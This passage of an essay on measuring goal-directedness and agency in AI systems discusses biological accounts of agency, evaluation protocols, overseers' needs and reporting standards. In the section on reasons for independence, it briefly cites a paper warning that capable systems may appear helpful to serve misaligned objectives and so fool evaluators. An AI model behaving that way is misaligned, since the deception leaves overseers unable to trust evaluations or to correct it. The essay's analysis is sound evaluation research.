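The test doesn't require a candidate goal, and anyone who repeated the simulations should get the same curves. The classes are less reliable. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. By their own definitions, both seem to belong in Class II. In a Class I system one can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but one can't work out a room's exact temperature just from knowing that the heater is on. The simulated switch is in Class I only because it flips on a timer, whatever its input.

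The boundary between Classes II and III matters more, because only Class III systems can be agents. Suppose a thermostat lowers its own setting by 1°C every tenth time the heater comes on. Two observers could describe it differently and both be accurate. One says that its rule changes from "heat below 20°C" to "heat below 19°C", which puts it in Class III. The other says that it always follows the rule "heat below the stored number, and reduce that number by 1 after every ten starts", which puts it in Class II.

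The same is true of the adaptive memristor. Its equations never change, only the values of their variables, and Kagan and colleagues give this same reason for placing the ordinary memristor in Class II. They note that the adaptive variables change more slowly than the memory, so one could agree to treat slow variables as part of the rule. But then the observer has to decide how slow is slow enough, just as Kenton and colleagues' observer has to decide how long a round lasts. The hierarchy therefore depends on a frame too, although it requires fewer choices than a search for goals.

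### Goals that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a genuine agent defines its own boundary and sets the norms by which its actions succeed or fail. They argue that an observer can't be what makes an agent an individual, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to make it an individual, and so on forever.

Their main example is a bacterium. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. In their definition, each process in such a system depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down by itself. The bacterium needs sugar from the surrounding water, but that sugar isn't part of the bacterium because it doesn't depend on the bacterium's processes.

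This organisation also gives the bacterium a norm. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to keep itself going. When it swims towards food, it regulates its dealings with its surroundings in a way that helps it to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to several cases, with the goal and the adaptation combined into one condition:

| Case | Defines itself? | Active source? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
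|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the person with tremors is still an agent when walking or talking. The account also seems to rule out a candle flame as an agent. The flame helps to sustain itself by melting wax, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low, so it doesn't regulate anything.

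Whether a bacterium will die without sugar doesn't depend on who is observing it. This gives a clear sense in which a goal can belong to a system. It also identifies a specific difference between organisms and most machines, which Searle's appeal to the biological powers of the brain did not do.

The argument about an endless series of observers is weaker, because an observer has to exist before it can draw a boundary, but nobody has to identify it as an agent first. For example, Orseau and colleagues' program can compare hypotheses about a triangle even if nobody has drawn a boundary around the program.

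Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that an observer modelling a system can often choose whether to treat something as a condition that the agent regulates or as an ordinary part of the interaction. They leave open whether things that depend on an agent are part of it. A beaver needs its dam, and the dam would decay without the beaver, so their criterion might count the dam as part of the agent. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that approaches like theirs can count as agents systems that merely contain humans, such as groups or people combined with machines. If so, the same person may belong to several overlapping agents.

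Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition would apply almost automatically to a model whose variables had no labels, and that theirs isn't complete enough for this. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) takes a step in that direction by counting a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, if two lamps are each on half the time and always on at the same time, the probability that both are on is 1/2, twice what it would be if they were unrelated. For larger patterns, the measure makes this comparison for every way of dividing the pattern into parts and takes the lowest score.

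This calculation doesn't require an observer to draw the boundary, though someone still has to supply the variables. Biehl notes that the calculation isn't feasible for large systems without approximations, that soap bubbles also qualify as entities, and that the thesis doesn't define what it is to pursue a goal.

Supporters of the biological view disagree about whether machines can be agents. *Defining Agency* treats life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggests that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves much as living things do. It excludes systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, argues that people who want to build artificial agents need to study how living things came to produce agents. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) goes further, claiming that algorithms will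 never be more than tools for real agents.

On the biological view, AlphaGo's policy network has no goal of its own, because losing a game doesn't threaten its existence, but it still beats most people who play it. Whether a goal belongs to a system is a separate question from how well it predicts the system's behaviour, even for animals. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to breed and then dies. The goal of reaching the breeding ground predicts its journey very well, though the journey doesn't keep the salmon alive.

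### Facts about a system and an observer

Vingean agency is a relation between a system and an observer, much as being taller is a relation between two people. One can read claims about agency in general the same way. "The triangle is an agent" is incomplete because it leaves out the observer. The complete claim is that an observer who can consider the goal but not the rule predicts the triangle best as an agent, and Ines and Omar should both accept it. More generally, the claim would be that observers of a certain kind, using a certain frame, predict a system best by attributing a goal to it. This claim is relational but observer-independent, just as "Kasparov plans better than Ines" is.

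Abel and colleagues, Dennett, and Orseau and colleagues all come close to this relational reading, though none of them states it in quite these terms. It is also a reply to Kagan and colleagues, since a relation between a system and an observer is as objective as a difference in height. Rajcic and Søgaard write that measurements of goal-directedness reveal only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, and conclude that such measurements aren't objective. If the relational reading is right, their first statement is true, but their conclusion holds only for claims that don't specify the framework.

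Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, discusses a similar view about causes. On this view, agents divide the world into causes and effects according to what they can know and use, but causal relations still count as objective for agents like them. Evans goes further than the relational reading by holding that what an agent can know partly constitutes what exists for that agent. Accepting this about causes would make it harder to use causal experiments as a neutral way of finding agents.

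The relational reading can seem too easy, because adding enough detail makes almost any claim observer-independent. For example, "Olives taste good to Omar" is true for everyone if it is true at all. The reading therefore lets observers agree without showing how much their answers vary. Leaving the observer out of a score does little harm if every observer who might have to deal with the system would get nearly the same score, but it is misleading if competent observers would get very different ones.

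### Reasons for wanting independence

Most of these papers discuss whether a measure of goal-directedness can be observer-independent, and say less about whether it should be. Whether it should be depends on what people want to use it for.

A measure of goal-directedness can be used to compare systems that different evaluators have tested. MEG can change when an evaluator divides the same movements into finer actions. If two companies divided the movements of identical systems differently, a customer might think that one system was more goal-directed. Agreeing on a standard list of actions would make the scores comparable, though the list would be partly a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

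Rules with fixed thresholds need the same stability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol that assigns AI systems levels of intentionality, which serve as thresholds for managing risk. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context, and at level 3 it keeps the goal despite distractions or moderate disturbances. If the level depended on how well the evaluator could plan, as Demski's condition does, a company could bring its system below a threshold by hiring evaluators who plan better.

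That would be a bad result because the system's effects wouldn't have changed. If a researcher learned to predict every move of AlphaGo's policy network, the network would still beat the same amateurs. Someone who understands a system better may be able to prevent harm, but only if they can act on what they know.

A measure that depends on what an evaluator can see has a further weakness when systems behave well for the wrong reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that successful behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because appearing helpful may serve a system's misaligned objectives. An evaluator who saw only such a system's ordinary work would give it the same score as a system that was actually helpful. A standard frame wouldn't solve this problem if it tested only ordinary work.

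### Reasons for naming the observer

An overseer, meaning a person or program that supervises a system, needs to know what that overseer can predict. If Ines has ten minutes to approve or reject each plan a system proposes, it does not help her that an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power could foresee all the consequences.

In the earlier chess example, she could predict the program's victory much better than its moves. If she wants the program to win, she can leave the moves to it. If it were playing against her, she would know that she was likely to lose but not how. A score averaged over all observers would hide this gap between her two predictions, which she needs to know about. She could check her estimates by writing down forecasts of the program's moves and results in a hundred games and comparing them with what happened.

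Overseers also differ in what they are trying to prevent, so they may need different target variables. An overseer worried about deleted files and one worried about leaked data would have reason to measure the same system differently.

These needs are compatible. An evaluator could publish a score from a standard frame and separately measure how well the people who will supervise the system can predict it. Combining both into a single number would serve neither purpose well. Similarly, a car's stopping distance depends on both its brakes and its driver's reactions. A regulator can test the brakes of every model at the same speed on the same surface, and each driver can still find out how quickly they react.

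### Watching simulations instead

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that evaluators stop trying to detect goals and instead observe systems in realistic simulations, as flying schools train pilots in simulators before letting them carry passengers. The simulation would contain several agents acting on one another and on their environment. Evaluators would study whether a system's behaviour persists, whether it respects norms and what effects it has, without assuming that the system has intentions. They cite work by Piatti and colleagues on whether language models cooperate in simulated games.

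A practical advantage of measuring behavior is that the result is the same whichever goal explains it. For example, an evaluator can find out whether a system deletes files it was told to keep by counting the files. The simulation also includes other agents, which cause problems for MEG when they react to the system being measured.

Simulations don't remove the observer's choices, though. Someone has to decide what the simulated world contains, how long to run it and which events to record. An evaluator who looks for persistence must also say in what respect the behaviour persists. A mouse that turns left, right and left again is persistent if the evaluator tracks its distance from the cheese, but not if they track its direction.

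Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge other limits. Results from a simulation are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles the situations in which people will use the system. Those situations keep changing, so a simulation based on how people use language models today may be a poor guide to how they will use them in a few years. When something goes wrong only in a simulation, it can also be hard to judge how much harm it would have done outside it.

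### What others would need to reproduce a result

Rajcic and Søgaard don't want researchers to abandon existing measures. They ask them to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use each measure only where its assumptions are appropriate. They don't list what to state, but the cases discussed so far suggest a minimum. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, a report of its MEG might contain the following:

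| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and boundary | One mouse, including its sense of smell, after its training has ended |
| Possible actions | Left or right, one choice per trial |
| Target variables and candidate goals | Whether the mouse gets the cheese |
| Situations and interventions | 100 trials, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side and no other changes |
| How a goal predicts actions | The most random policy that gets the cheese equally often |
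| Baseline | A uniform guess |
| Result | 0.19, using natural logarithms |

The first row would be much longer for a language model. It would have to include the exact version of the weights, the instructions, the tools, any stored memory, and whether the model could reason before acting. The instructions belong there because one added instruction made GPT-5.5 much more consistent in Ye's experiment. If the measure uses internal states, the report should also specify which layers the evaluators read and when, and how they trained any probe.

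Some measures need more information about the observer. The agents-and-devices formalism needs the prior and the full list of goals and mechanisms considered. Demski's condition needs the plans the observer could find and the time and computing power available to find them. When the observer is a person, the report should describe that person's training and prior knowledge of the system.

Evaluators should also report how much the score changes in other reasonable frames, ideally ones they listed in advance. With two boundaries, three sets of target variables and two baselines, they would have twelve frames to try. A high score in all twelve would be much better evidence than a high score in one frame that they picked afterwards.

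With this information, a second group that gets a different score can tell whether it has failed to reproduce the result or is seeing ordinary chance variation. In 100 trials, a mouse with an 80% success rate will typically find the cheese between 76 and 84 times, which gives a MEG between 0.14 and 0.25. A second group that got 0.25 would have no reason to dispute the first group's 0.19, but a score of 0.5 would suggest something about the mouse or the test was different. If the second group had used the mouse's position as its only target variable, it would have got a score close to zero, and without the table nobody could tell that the groups had measured different things.
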